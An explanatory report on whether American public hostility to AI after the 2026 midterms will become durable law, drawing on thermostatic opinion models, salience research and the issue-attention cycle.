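# Will the Public Backlash Against AI Become Lasting Law? Opinion Models, Precedents and Forecasts

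## What is being forecast, and the terms it needs

On 3 November 2026 the United States held its midterms, the congressional elections halfway through a president's term. Some towns and counties also voted on data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI and most other online services. Voters went against the data centers in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). A week later Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Yet the same voters listed AI companies and data centers among the industries they wanted the victorious Democrats to crack down on, as Mills (2026) reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

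Hostility to AI in the United States is therefore widespread, but most voters give the issue little weight. Whether this hostility leads to law, and whether that law lasts, depends on several factors that can vary independently.

### Four links between a mood and a lasting law

The chain from mood to law has four links:

1. Persistence: the public stays hostile to AI for years.
2. Salience: enough people come to care about AI, relative to other issues, that politicians see votes in it.
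3. Enactment: lawmakers pass a binding rule.
4. Survival: the rule is still working years later, under different politicians.

Most polling bears only on persistence. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a typical Quinnipiac poll, in which more than half of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 91% wanted safety guardrails. Support for guardrails therefore has almost no room to rise. Yet Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that, by mid-September 2026, none of the 11 AI bills that committees had cleared over the summer had reached the floor of the House of Representatives. The bills were probably not held up by a lack of public support for the general idea.

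A forecast of persistence is not a forecast of survival, mainly because different people control each link. The public decides whether it goes on disliking AI, a few hundred legislators and one president decide on enactment, and judges, agency officials and a future Congress decide on survival. The step from persistence to salience is also weaker than it looks. *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of the survey research, points out that what people think about something differs from what they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

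In the notation of probability, the chance that a durable law arrives by this route is

P(persistence) × P(salience, given persistence) × P(enactment, given both) × P(survival, given enactment by this route).

Four steps can each be more likely than not and still be unlikely to all happen. Multiplying their probabilities also gives only part of the chance of a law, because a law could pass in other ways. Even if AI stays near the bottom of voters' lists of concerns, Congress might act after an accident, or because AI companies would rather have one national rule than fifty state ones. Public hostility only has to last until a law passes, because officials can go on enforcing a rule even if people forget about it.

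### The terms

A *backlash* is a broad and organised negative public reaction to a technology or policy, expressed in polls, protests, votes or refusal to use the technology. Poor poll results without organised opposition do not count as one. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) describes a small backlash in Wilmington, Ohio, where residents gathered enough signatures to put four data center rezonings on the ballot and then overturned all four.

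A *policy constraint* is a binding rule (a statute, regulation, local ban or court order) that stops developers from doing something they would otherwise do, or makes it more expensive. Grove City, Ohio, adopted one in November. According to Bonatesta, developers there now need voters' approval for any project that covers over 50 acres, draws over 20 megawatts of power or uses over half a million gallons of water a day. Two Illinois measures that only recorded opposition to data centers are evidence of backlash but not policy constraints.

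Voluntary pledges fall outside the definition, however detailed they are. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies made the same distinction in a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders. They welcomed AI companies' recent commitments to transparency, but called them "ultimately only voluntary" and asked for standards that are "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" (ARI, 2026).

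A constraint is *durable* if it is still in force and enforced, without being gutted, at least five years after adoption and after a change in the party in power. An example would be an audit rule adopted in 2027 that a president of the other party still enforces in 2032. A rule is gutted if it stays on the books but exemptions, postponed start dates or an agency without staff leave it with no effect. Some constraints are designed to expire too soon to be durable. Three towns in Maine adopted six-month moratoriums on data center building, which will run out unless the towns renew them.

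*Salience* is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues, whichever side they take. Someone who would vote against a data center in their town but chooses a senator based on grocery prices has a firm opinion about data centers, but the issue has low salience for them. Salience is hard to measure. Lundry describes an experiment by the polling firm TrueDot.ai, which OpenAI paid for, on 1,952 registered voters in late October. Interviewers asked a random half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". They first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked "how much" only if the answer was yes. Of everyone in that half, 33% reported an influence. The 24-point gap comes from wording alone, so a salience figure is hard to interpret without knowing the question asked.

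*Relative preference* is whether people want more or less of a policy than they now have. Someone who wants more AI regulation in 2026 may think the amount is "about right" in 2030, even if her opinion of AI hasn't changed, because Congress has passed a law in between.

To see how attitude, relative preference and salience fit together in one person, suppose a pollster asks three questions of 1,000 adults who have just voted.

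| Question | Answers | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI good or bad for society? | 700 say "bad" | Attitude |
| Should the government regulate AI more, less, or as much as now? | 800 say "more" | Relative preference |
| Which issue decided your vote? | 600 say "prices", 10 say "AI" | Salience |

At least 100 of the 1,000 respondents must have given all three answers, although the answers look as though they come from different electorates. Only 300 people did not say "bad", 200 did not say "more" and 400 did not say "prices", so at most 900 left out one or more of the three. If the answers were statistically independent, 336 people would have given all three.

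One of these people thinks AI does harm, wants stricter law, and has seen her grocery bill go up. If the two candidates agree about AI, or she can't tell them apart on it, her view of AI can't affect her vote. If they differ, she still votes on prices. A politician who reads only the first two rows will expect her to punish a vote against regulation, but she won't, at least for now. If Congress then passed a strict AI law and the pollster asked again, the 800 who want stricter law might fall to 450 while the 700 who think AI does harm stayed the same, because the second question is about the gap between the law people want and the law they have.

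Something close to this happened in November. In the exit poll reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most Republicans opposed a data center in their community but voted predominantly for Republican candidates. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, which may mean the issue moved some votes. But Democrats were also more likely to oppose data centers in the first place, and an exit poll can't separate the two explanations. Costs were the larger issue. In Echelon Insights' *November 2026 Verified Voter Omnibus* (2026), 86% of voters wanted the new Congress to make lowering costs one of its highest priorities.

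### How a rule becomes law in the United States

A federal statute has to pass the House of Representatives and the Senate and survive any presidential veto. The House decides by simple majority. In the Senate, which has 100 members, a minority can block most bills by refusing to end debate, a tactic called the filibuster. Senators can end the debate through a procedure called cloture. Sixteen senators file a motion, the vote normally comes on the second day of session afterwards, and three-fifths of all senators, normally 60, must vote in favor. Most bills face this threshold at least twice, once on the motion to take up the bill and once on the bill itself, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate*.

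Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, their largest majority since 2009 but still four short of the 60 votes needed to end a filibuster (Greene 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). Budget bills on spending and taxes can pass with 51 votes, but strict rules limit their content, and a requirement that AI companies submit to audits would be hard to include.

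The majority could also change the rule with 51 votes. The change would pass even if five Democrats defected, but at least four have publicly opposed outright abolition, according to Independent Voter News' *Will Democrats End the Senate Filibuster?* (2026). A narrower proposal from Senators Jeff Merkley, a Democrat, and Steve Daines, a Republican, might matter more for AI. It would keep the 60-vote threshold but let bipartisan bills pass with a simple majority. The package needs 67 votes, according to Mesa's *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* (2026).

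A bill that gets past the filibuster can still be vetoed. President Trump holds the veto until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats are 11 votes short of that in the Senate. A federal AI statute can therefore become law before 2029 only if Trump lets it through or many Republicans vote to override him.

The 60-vote hurdle also protects existing laws, since opponents need 60 votes to repeal them. It gives much less protection against gutting, because an agency can stop bringing cases without a vote in Congress, and a budget bill that passes with 51 votes can cut the agency's funding.

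States can pass their own AI laws without waiting for Congress. Towns and counties have narrower powers, which they get from their states, and the most important for AI is control over land use. This gives local voters direct influence over data centers but almost none over how companies train or release models.

*Preemption* is the power of federal law to override state law on the same subject, and it rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution. It is express when Congress writes the override into the text, and implied when courts infer it from the law's structure and purpose (Adkins and Pepper, *Federal Preemption*, 2023). A president cannot preempt state law alone. Trump's executive order of December 2025 on a national AI framework did not itself preempt, repeal or invalidate any state law, as the law firm Baker Botts pointed out in *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape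 the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The order directed agencies to act, and in January 2026 the Justice Department formed a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

Because of preemption, a new federal law can reduce total constraint. States can add to a federal floor, but a mild federal ceiling can override a stricter state rule. Congress has considered both approaches in 2026. The original FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July, aimed to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By early December, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI before it, including a revised FRONTIER Act, and none would preempt stronger state laws, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

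### Three questions with dates

"Will the backlash last?" has no answer that two people who disagree about AI would both accept. The following questions do, or come close.

**Will a federal statute that puts a binding duty on the developers of the most advanced AI models become law by 31 December 2028, and will that duty still be in force and enforced on 31 December 2033?**

The duty could be an independent audit, incident reporting or an assessment of catastrophic risk, all of which were in the original FRONTIER Act. It could also be government approval before release, which Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require. Executive orders and company pledges do not count, nor do statutes that deal only with data centers, children's chatbots or the government's own use of AI.

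The first date covers all of the next Congress, and the second adds the five years required for durability. The answer to the survival question is no if Congress has repealed the duty, a court has struck it down, or its start date has not arrived. It is also no if the responsible agency has neither collected a required filing nor opened a case in the two years before the deadline.

For a federal law, a change in the party in power means that a president from a different party than the signer takes office, which could happen in January 2029 or January 2033. If Republicans win both presidential elections, a law that Trump signs could pass the test of dates without ever being in force under a president from another party. The answer to the question would then be yes, even though the law would not yet count as durable.

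**Will Congress, by 31 December 2028, enact a statute that expressly preempts state laws on the safety of advanced AI models?**

A temporary override counts if it lasts a year or more, which would include a moratorium on state AI laws like those some in Washington have proposed. Implied preemption does not count, because courts can take years to settle it. The answers to this question and the one about a federal duty can both be yes, since one statute could override state laws and create a federal duty. If Congress overrode state laws without creating a federal duty, developers would be less constrained than they are today.

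**Of the 22 binding, open-ended limits on data centers that local voters approved on 3 November 2026, will at least 11 still be in force on 31 December 2031?**

The 22 limits come from Bonatesta's list of 27 voter-approved measures, excluding the two non-binding votes in Illinois and the three six-month moratoriums in Maine. They comprise 17 full or partial bans, two zoning measures, two requirements for voter approval and one financial guarantee. Since these rules have already passed, the question is only whether they survive. Many local councils have no party labels, so only the five-year condition applies. A limit is gone if the town repeals it, a court voids it or a state law overrides it, which can happen even if the town still supports the limit.

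## The thermostatic model of public opinion

The thermostatic model holds that people ask for more of a policy when government does less than they want, and ask for less once government has gone too far. Christopher Wlezien's *The Public as Thermostat* (1995) compares this to home heating, where a thermostat switches the boiler on when a room is colder than its setting and off when the room has warmed up. If the model applies to AI, demand for stricter rules should drop once Congress passes some, and that drop would look like a fading backlash in the polls.

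### The equations

The model starts from a definition:

R = P* − P

P is how much of a policy government supplies, P* is how much the public would prefer, and R is the relative preference, positive when people want more of the policy and negative when they want less. Wlezien takes P* to be the preference of the median person, who would be in the middle if everyone lined up from wanting least to wanting most. The model requires only that some people want more than others, not that they have a figure in mind.

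If Δ is the change from one year to the next, then ΔR = ΔP* − ΔP. When demand for regulation falls in a poll, either people have changed their minds (P* fell) or government has regulated more (P rose), and the poll alone can't show which.

Pollsters measure R all the time, by asking whether government spends "too much, too little, or about the right amount" on something. They rarely ask about P*, because few people could say how many billions they would like to see spent on health. Stuart Soroka and Wlezien (2004), in *Degrees of Democracy*, a working paper that they later expanded into a 2010 book of the same name, therefore replace P* with something measurable that ought to move it:

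Rₜ = a + β₁Pₜ + β₂Wₜ + eₜ

- Rₜ is net support in year t: the percentage who answer "too little" minus the percentage who answer "too much".
- a is a constant.
- Pₜ is actual spending in year t, and β₁ is the number of points by which net support changes when spending rises by one unit.
- Wₜ is the stand-in for P*. For defense it is how much Americans disliked the Soviet Union, and later Russia. β₂ is its effect on net support.
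- eₜ is the error, meaning everything else that moved opinion that year.

The model predicts that β₁ is negative. Soroka and Wlezien call this half *public responsiveness*. The other half, *policy representation*, runs from opinion to policy:

ΔPₜ = ρ + β₃Rₜ₋₁ + β₄Zₜ₋₁ + μₜ

Here ΔPₜ is the change in spending, ρ is a constant, Rₜ₋₁ is last year's net support, Zₜ₋₁ is everything else that drives spending (above all, which party governs), and μₜ is the error. β₃ is the effect of opinion, and β₄ is the effect of those other factors. The equation uses last year's opinion because governments write most of a budget the year before it takes effect. If politicians follow the public, β₃ is positive.

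Soroka and Wlezien also give a version that multiplies Rₜ₋₁ by Sₜ₋₁, a salience score between 0 and 1. When S is 0, politicians ignore the public's demand, however large it is.

### A law passes, and then it doesn't

Suppose the strictness of AI rules runs from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a ban). Rules start at 20. As people hear about more harms, the strictness they prefer climbs from 30 to 50 and stays there. Let β₃ be 0.8, and ignore the constant, the other factors and the errors.

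In the first run, the salience of AI, S, is 0 until period 3, when an accident raises it to 1 for one period. Politicians then close 80% of the 30-point gap, so the law becomes 24 points stricter in period 4. In the second run there is no accident, and S stays at 0.

| Period | Preferred strictness P* | Law passes: actual P | Law passes: demand R | No law: actual P | No law: demand R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
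| 1 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| 2 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 50 | 44 | 6 | 20 | 30 |
| 5 | 50 | 44 | 6 | 20 | 30 |

In period 5 the public prefers the same rules in both runs, but demand for more is 30 points where no law passed and 6 where one did. Those 6 points also favor keeping the law, since on balance people still want slightly more regulation, not less. Repeal would return demand to 30. If the law had overshot to 65, R would be −15 and the public would side with the law's opponents.

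The example is also an imperfect guide to AI. Budgets come with an annual figure that researchers can use for P, but nobody publishes one for the strictness of regulation, which voters would find harder to notice.

### What the spending data show

Wlezien tested the model on American opinion and federal budgets from 1977 to 1991. Defense gave the clearest result. When Congress raised defense appropriations (the money it authorizes) by 1% after inflation, net support for more defense spending fell by 2.7 points. P* also moved, with each extra point of net dislike of the Soviet Union raising net support by 0.66 points in the same year and 0.60 in the next. The equation accounted for 84% of the variation, though a good fit is less impressive with only 15 yearly observations. The result held without 1981 and 1982, the years of the largest increases.

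A 1% rise in total appropriations for social programs (welfare, health, education, the environment and cities) cut net support by 0.18 points, a fifteenth of the effect for defense. Welfare was the only program whose own appropriations had a reliable effect on demand for it, so Americans seem to have noticed whether government was cutting or expanding social programs in general more than they noticed changes to individual budgets.

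Soroka and Wlezien repeated the exercise with actual outlays, the only figures available for all three of their countries.

| | United States (from 1976) | Britain (1978 to 1995) | Canada (from 1984) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | $10 billion more (3.3%) cuts net support by 2.1 points | £1 billion more (4%) cuts net support by 15 points | Weak response, which disappears in one version of the equation |
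| Domestic programs | Net support falls in all five areas | Net support falls by 4.0 points per £1 billion for health and 5.6 for education; weaker for roads | Reliable response only for welfare and the environment |

The British figure for defense is not strictly comparable to the American one, because the American equation includes the previous year's opinion and so captures only the first-year effect. But the ranking matches what Soroka and Wlezien expected. In Britain the national government decided almost everything, so people could see who was doing what. In federal countries several governments make policy on the same subject, which muddles the news about "government". Canada is among the most federal democracies in the world, and its public reacted much more to the general level of social spending than to particular budgets. Three countries are too few to establish this, and some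 of the Canadian series cover only 14 years. Still, the result is discouraging for AI, because Americans get their AI rules from the federal government, fifty states and thousands of local governments.

Pacheco (2013), in *The thermostatic model of responsiveness in the American States*, found that when a state spends more on education or welfare, its residents' demand for further spending falls, even after accounting for federal spending. In that study, both the public's response and the politicians' response depended on salience.

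Salience may also explain why the model fails for some kinds of federal spending. Wlezien found no reliable public response to spending on crime, foreign aid or space exploration, and suggested that people care less about these budgets and so learn little about them. People seem to get most of what they do learn from the news media. In the Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022), Soroka and Wlezien describe television and newspaper coverage as a good signal of the direction of national policy, and say that the whole public responds to this signal, not only the best informed.

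In Wlezien's data, people responded to appropriations but not separately to outlays, so they reacted when Congress announced a decision, before most of the money was spent. If AI regulation works the same way, demand for it could ease when a president signs a law, a year or two before the law takes effect. That would be a good time for the industry to ask for a postponement, because the public would think the problem was dealt with. This is an extrapolation from budgets, and nobody has tested it on AI.

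The evidence that policy follows opinion is weaker. Soroka and Wlezien estimate that a 22-point rise in net support for defense spending led to about $8.9 billion more in the next American budget and £0.6 billion more in the next British one, between 3% and 4% of the average defense budget in each country. In American domestic policy, spending followed opinion on welfare, health, education and the environment, but not on cities. These estimates leave out public debt. When debt is included, the effect of opinion on defense outlays shrinks to almost nothing and the effect on education is no longer reliable. Soroka and Wlezien leave debt out because it overlaps heavily with party control and its estimated effect on domestic spending has the wrong sign, but a reader could reasonably trust the model's account of how the public responds to policy more than its account of how governments respond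 to opinion.

British governments responded less to public opinion on domestic policy than American ones did. Their domestic spending reliably followed opinion only on health, although the British public noticed budget changes better than the American public did. Soroka and Wlezien attribute the weaker response to the parliamentary system, where a cabinet with a majority can do much as it likes between elections.

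### Policy, or the president's party?

Most people follow politics only loosely, so it is a little odd that the thermostatic model works. *The Dynamics of Public Opinion* (Atkinson, Coggins and colleagues, 2021) explains how an inattentive public can still behave like a thermostat. In its *implied* thermostatic model, people need to know only that Democrats expand government while Republicans shrink it, and which party holds the White House, to infer which way policy is moving. One of its examples is the Affordable Care Act, Barack Obama's health insurance law. The law's central feature, a requirement to buy insurance, came from a conservative think tank, but the public saw the law as very liberal because Obama backed it and almost only Democrats voted for it.

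Suppose Democratic policy sits at 30 on a left-to-right scale and Republican policy at 70, with a third of voters to the left of 30, a third between the two and a third to the right of 70. If voters can only answer "more" or "less" government, a third ask for more under a Democrat and two thirds do under a Republican, even though nobody has changed their mind.

*Beyond the Thermostat* (Coggins, Stimson and colleagues, 2018), an earlier draft by the same four researchers, gives the test in full. For each issue, they took the yearly change in the liberal share of opinion and reversed its sign under Republican presidents, so a negative average means opinion moved away from the president's party. The results fall into three groups.

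*Partisan issues* are those on which the parties regularly take opposite sides, such as taxes, health care and the size of government. Opinion moved against the president's party in 20 of 21 such series, and the movement was statistically significant in 11 of them. On regulation of business, opinion moved 0.41 points a year, or about 1.6 points in a four-year term.

*Nonpartisan issues* include space, public lands and Social Security, where the parties mostly offer the same thing or disagree only occasionally. None of the ten series moved reliably against the president's party, and opinion on science and technology moved toward it by 1.5 points a year.

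*Cultural shifts* move in one direction for decades, whoever is president. Support for the equality of black Americans rose by 3.5 points a decade, of women by 4.4 and of gay people by 6.8. These shifts happen because people change their minds, often in response to a social movement or a shocking event, and because younger generations replace older ones. Among Americans born before 1895, 21% gave the strongest answer in favor of women's equality, compared with 70% of those born in 1991 or later. Within each generation, support also rose by about 0.6 points a year.

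On this account, whether opinion on an issue behaves like a thermostat depends on whether the parties give clear and opposite cues, and on whether something has changed what people want in absolute terms. The issue's importance doesn't explain the difference, because voters care a great deal about crime and civil rights, and opinion on neither behaves like a thermostat.

The researchers acknowledge that they sorted the issues into groups by judgment, and the partisan series overlap (health and health care reform are both on the list, as are abortion and a privacy series that includes it), so 20 out of 21 is weaker evidence than it looks. The third group may also be more affected by politics than the long trends suggest. Democracy Fund's *Pushed and Pulled*, with data up to 2024, links the changes in attitudes to racial inequality around 2020 to Trump's polarizing presidency and the attention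 to racial justice after George Floyd's murder. Since 2021, liberal attitudes have declined modestly among Democrats, which the study attributes to less media attention.

Wlezien had already considered whether people react to the president and not to the budget. His additional analyses found that the response to appropriations was not just a response to the president's party, but he expected people to rely on party where they knew less about policy. People probably respond to both. Regulation is less visible than defense spending, and the most direct evidence about it, the series on business, comes from the test of party. The implied model is therefore at least as relevant to AI as the original.

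### Immigration since 2024

American opinion on immigration has shifted sharply since 2024. The share of Americans who told the polling firm Gallup they wanted less immigration fell from 55% in June 2024 to 30% in June 2025, and opinion moved in all the major party groups (Gallup, 2025). Between those polls, Donald Trump returned to the White House and stepped up deportations. The change has lasted, with 29% wanting less immigration in June 2026 (FOX 13 News, *New poll reveals how Americans view immigration*, 2026). The share wanting more was 31%, up from 26% a year earlier (Axios, *Americans warm to immigration as Trump ramps up deportations*, 2025). *Fewer Americans See Immigration as Critical Threat; Two-Thirds Back Citizenship Path* (Kafura, 2026), which draws on another pollster's data, finds Americans far less likely than before to call immigration a critical threat.

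Gallup's *Americans' Support for Immigration Down, Still Strong* shows that the share who called immigration a good thing for the country fell from a record 79% to 73% over the same year. Meanwhile, the share who wanted more immigration rose slightly. Both changes are near the edge of sampling error for polls of this size, but they fit the distinction between an attitude and a relative preference.

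The events of 2025 can't show which mechanism was at work, because enforcement became stricter, illegal border crossings fell sharply, and the presidency changed parties, all within months. People may have been responding to the policy, the number of crossings, or Trump.

Older figures from the same question help a little. According to Gallup (2026), the share who wanted less immigration fell from 65% in June 1995 to 38% in September 2000. Bill Clinton was president throughout, so a change of president can't explain the fall, though Congress tightened immigration law in 1996, which may explain some of it. The share then jumped from 41% in June 2001 to 58% in October, after the September 11 attacks, with George W. Bush president throughout. In the model's terms, P* had shifted suddenly, as it did when fear of the Soviet Union raised demand for defense.

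### Three predictions for a technology

For a technology like AI, these mechanisms lead to different forecasts.

If people react to *policy*, demand for rules falls once the government adopts them, whoever is president. It rises again if Congress repeals those rules or overrides state laws without replacing them.

If people react to the *spread of the technology*, P* rises as more of them meet AI at work, in school or in a planning dispute, and demand keeps rising after a law passes. If P* in the worked example had kept rising by 10 a period after the law was proposed, to 60 and then 70, demand would have been 16 just after the law passed and 26 a period later, almost back to where it was. This is consistent with R = P* − P, since the law still lowers demand below what it would have been. People may instead get used to AI, in which case P* would fall as the technology spreads.

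If people react to the *president's party*, demand for regulation rises under a Republican president and falls under a Democratic one, even if no rules change. If a Democrat took office in January 2029, demand for AI rules would then fall just as the White House became more willing to adopt them.

| What changes, with everything else the same | People react to policy | People react to the technology's spread | People react to the president's party |
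|---|---|---|---|
| A strict federal law takes effect | Demand falls | No change | No change |
| AI spreads and no new rules arrive | No change | Demand rises | No change |
| A Democrat succeeds a Republican president | No change until rules change | No change | Demand falls |

The party prediction applies only if AI becomes a partisan issue. If voters see it as a matter of business regulation, opinion would probably swing modestly against each president, judging by the record. If they see it as science and technology, opinion may not swing at all. The partisan cues are mixed in late 2026. Trump has tried to rein in state AI laws, but some of the leading bills in Congress have been bipartisan.

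To separate the three, a researcher would need one question about wanting more or less AI regulation, asked in the same words every year in every state, and could then estimate

ΔRₛₜ = α + β₁ΔPₛₜ + γΔTₛₜ + δDₜ + εₛₜ

where s is the state and t the year. R is the share who want stricter rules minus the share who want looser ones, P is a score for the rules in force, T is a measure of the technology's spread such as the share of adults who use AI at work, D is 1 under a Democratic president and −1 under a Republican, α is a constant and ε the error. A negative β₁ supports the policy account, a positive γ the spread account, and a negative δ the party account. States already differ in their AI laws, so the first two could have answers within a few years. But the president is the same in every state, so δ needs changes of party in the White House, and the next one can't come before January 2029.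 One change would be weak evidence, because much else will happen in the same year.

The states with the angriest voters will probably pass laws first, which would push β₁ upward by making laws and demand appear to rise together. Wlezien faced the same problem with budgets and pointed out that it makes a thermostatic response harder to detect, so a negative β₁ would still be fairly convincing.

A second kind of question would track P* itself by asking about a fixed rule, such as whether the law should require government approval before a company releases a powerful AI model. If Congress passed such a law and demand for "more regulation" fell while support for the fixed rule held, the law would have satisfied people. If both fell, people would have lost interest or changed their minds. Even answers about a fixed rule may partly reflect current policy. The Breakthrough Institute's *Beyond Thermostatic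 Response* argues that people who tell a pollster they are "very concerned" about something may mean only that politicians aren't concerned enough. The same may be true of people who say that AI is bad for society, in which case some of the hostility in today's polls could also ease once a law passes.

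## Salience, and why some laws outlast the mood behind them

In the worked example of the thermostatic model, the public wanted much stricter AI rules in both runs, but politicians acted only in the run where an accident made people care. Real legislatures also seem to respond more when people care, though less consistently.

### How often majorities get the policy they want

The American states are useful for comparing opinion with law, because fifty legislatures face the same issues with different publics. *The Democratic Deficit in the States* (Lax and Phillips, 2012) estimated each state's support for 39 policies, on subjects including abortion, law enforcement, health care and education. States were more likely to have a policy when more of their residents supported it, but policy matched the majority's view only about half the time.

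These results are compatible. Suppose support for an AI audit law in ten states is 40, 45, 52, 55, 58, 61, 64, 68, 72 and 76%, and legislators pass it only where support is above 65%. The three states with the most support get the law, so policy follows opinion closely. But in the five states with support between 52% and 64%, a majority wants the law and doesn't get it, so only half the states have the policy their majority wants.

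Lax and Phillips found that policy matched majority opinion more often on salient issues. *Democratic deficit on salient issues*, a follow-up with newer data on seven health and immigration policies, found that the match had improved somewhat over time. It also found that states were more likely to bring a policy into line with opinion when the majority was large. In the studies that political scientists had published in major journals by 2003, opinion also had a substantial effect on policy, even after researchers accounted for political organizations and elites, and the effect was larger on salient issues. Pollsters and scholars mostly study issues that are already prominent, so the effect on an average issue is probably smaller.

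Individual legislators match majority opinion somewhat more often than the laws they produce. Matsusaka (2025) found that they voted with the majority 66% of the time. Part of the difference may come from bills that never get a floor vote, such as the AI bills that cleared House committees in the summer of 2026.

The 91% of Americans who want AI safety guardrails are about as large a majority as exists. But Lax and Phillips compared each policy with opinion on that same policy, and "guardrails" isn't a specific policy. Support for a particular audit requirement with a stated cost would be lower.

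People who called an issue important did not consistently give it more weight when choosing a candidate, either in American election surveys from 1980 to 2008 or in an experiment that randomly varied two candidates' positions on five issues. So if more people tell pollsters that AI matters to them, that alone won't show that it affects how they vote.

### Who writes the rules when few people are watching

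Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares how France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands regulate hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers lead to reorganizations and layoffs, but the public rarely follows the rules that govern them. Parties and legislatures largely leave organized managers to make those rules. Culpepper attributes the managers' influence to superior lobbying capacity and the deference of legislators, not to campaign donations.

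Managers lose this advantage when people start to notice. *Quiet politics* (2011), a review of the book, gives the example of accounting firms' conflicts of interest, a dull subject until the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001. Enron's auditor had also earned large fees from it as a consultant. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which stops auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit. In the book's closing chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper concludes that "business power goes down as political salience goes up."

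Four countries and one field of law are a narrow base for such a general claim. Managers also share an interest in not losing their jobs to a takeover, while AI companies compete with one another and may want different rules. Still, the pattern seems to have lasted beyond the quieter politics of the 2000s. After a decade of populism, Culpepper judged in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) that business still does well with quiet lobbying on low-salience issues.

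If AI regulation works the same way, companies will have the most influence over the parts of a law that voters never hear about, such as which developers it covers, when it takes effect and how much money the agency gets. Legislators might pass a law because of public anger, and companies might then shape it through its definitions.

### The issue-attention cycle

High salience rarely lasts. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages, nearly always in the same order:

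1. Pre-problem. The problem exists, and some experts are alarmed, but the public hasn't noticed. Conditions are often worse at this stage than when the public does notice. Downs gave American racism, poverty and malnutrition as examples.
2. Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as the urban riots of 1965 to 1967, make the public aware of the problem. People also become confident that the country can solve it fairly quickly, partly because they press politicians to promise as much.
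3. Realizing the cost. People learn that a solution would take a lot of money and sacrifices by large groups, because the cause of the problem also benefits many of them. Cars create smog and traffic jams, but they also let millions of people travel as they like.
4. Gradual decline of interest. Some people get discouraged, some avoid a subject they find threatening, and others get bored. By then another issue is usually being discovered.
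5. Post-problem. The issue gets little attention, with occasional revivals, but more than it got before its discovery. Agencies and programs created at the height of interest usually remain.

Downs didn't say how long each stage lasts, so a forecaster can't use the cycle to predict when the AI backlash will end. The theory is also hard to refute, because if attention falls and then recovers, the recovery counts as one of the occasional revivals Downs described.

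Downs named three traits of problems that tend to go through the cycle, and AI fits them unevenly. First, a minority, usually less than 15% of the population, suffers much more than everyone else. People who live beside a data center or have lost work to AI are such a minority now, but would not be if job losses spread widely. Second, the arrangements that cause the problem benefit a majority or a powerful minority, which fits AI well. Third, the problem isn't exciting in itself, or no longer is. AI fits this trait badly because new systems keep making news, so attention to AI may fade more slowly than attention to smog did, or return more often.

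The environment, Downs's own example, partly confirmed his theory. Resources' *Environment an enduring concern* reported that by the 1980s Americans rarely named pollution when pollsters asked about the biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had lasted. The environment still decided few votes. Resources' *Public opinion on the environment* reported that 4% of voters called it their most important issue in 1984, 10% in 1988 and 5% in 1992, though this group voted overwhelmingly Democratic.

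By then Congress had already passed the Clean Air Act (1970), the Clean Water Act (1972) and the Endangered Species Act (1973). All three have outlasted the attention that helped produce them, though some presidents have enforced them much more vigorously than others.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) measured federal government activity by changes in federal organizations. In each policy area, activity peaked during or immediately after the peak of public concern. This suggests that Congress will be less likely to act on AI once attention falls, even if people's opinion of AI stays just as bad.

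### What the "most important problem" question measures

Researchers usually measure salience with Gallup's question about the country's most important problem. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, warned that the answers mix how much people care about an issue with how badly they think it is going. Someone who thinks the country is safe may care a great deal about national defense but never name it as a problem.

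Wlezien's definition, slightly simplified, is

problem score = importance weight × distance between what a person wants and what she gets

and the most important problem is the issue with the highest score. The importance weights of all issues add up to 1. Take a voter who cares about three issues, before and after inflation comes down:

| Issue | Importance weight | Distance before | Score before | Distance after | Score after |
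|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | 0.5 | 8 | 4.0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Health care | 0.3 | 4 | 1.2 | 4 | 1.2 |
| AI | 0.2 | 9 | 1.8 | 9 | 1.8 |

A voter can come to see AI as her most important problem without caring about it more than before or thinking it is going any worse. A recession would push it back down her list.

This happens in real data too. Wlezien compared the answers Gallup collected from 1973 to 2000 with two rough measures of how things were going, an index of leading economic indicators and how much Americans disliked Russia. These two measures accounted for 73% of the variation in economic answers, just under 60% for foreign affairs and about 68% for everything else. When the economy got worse, fewer people named defense. Changes in importance can explain at most the remaining variation, some of which is sampling error.

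Wlezien then tested whether the answers worked as a measure of salience in the thermostatic model. In years when more people named defense as the top problem, the public did not react more strongly to changes in the defense budget. Politicians may have followed opinion on defense a little more closely in some years, but this showed up only after Wlezien removed the part of the answers that depended on how things were going, and even then the result was borderline (p = 0.07, one-tailed).

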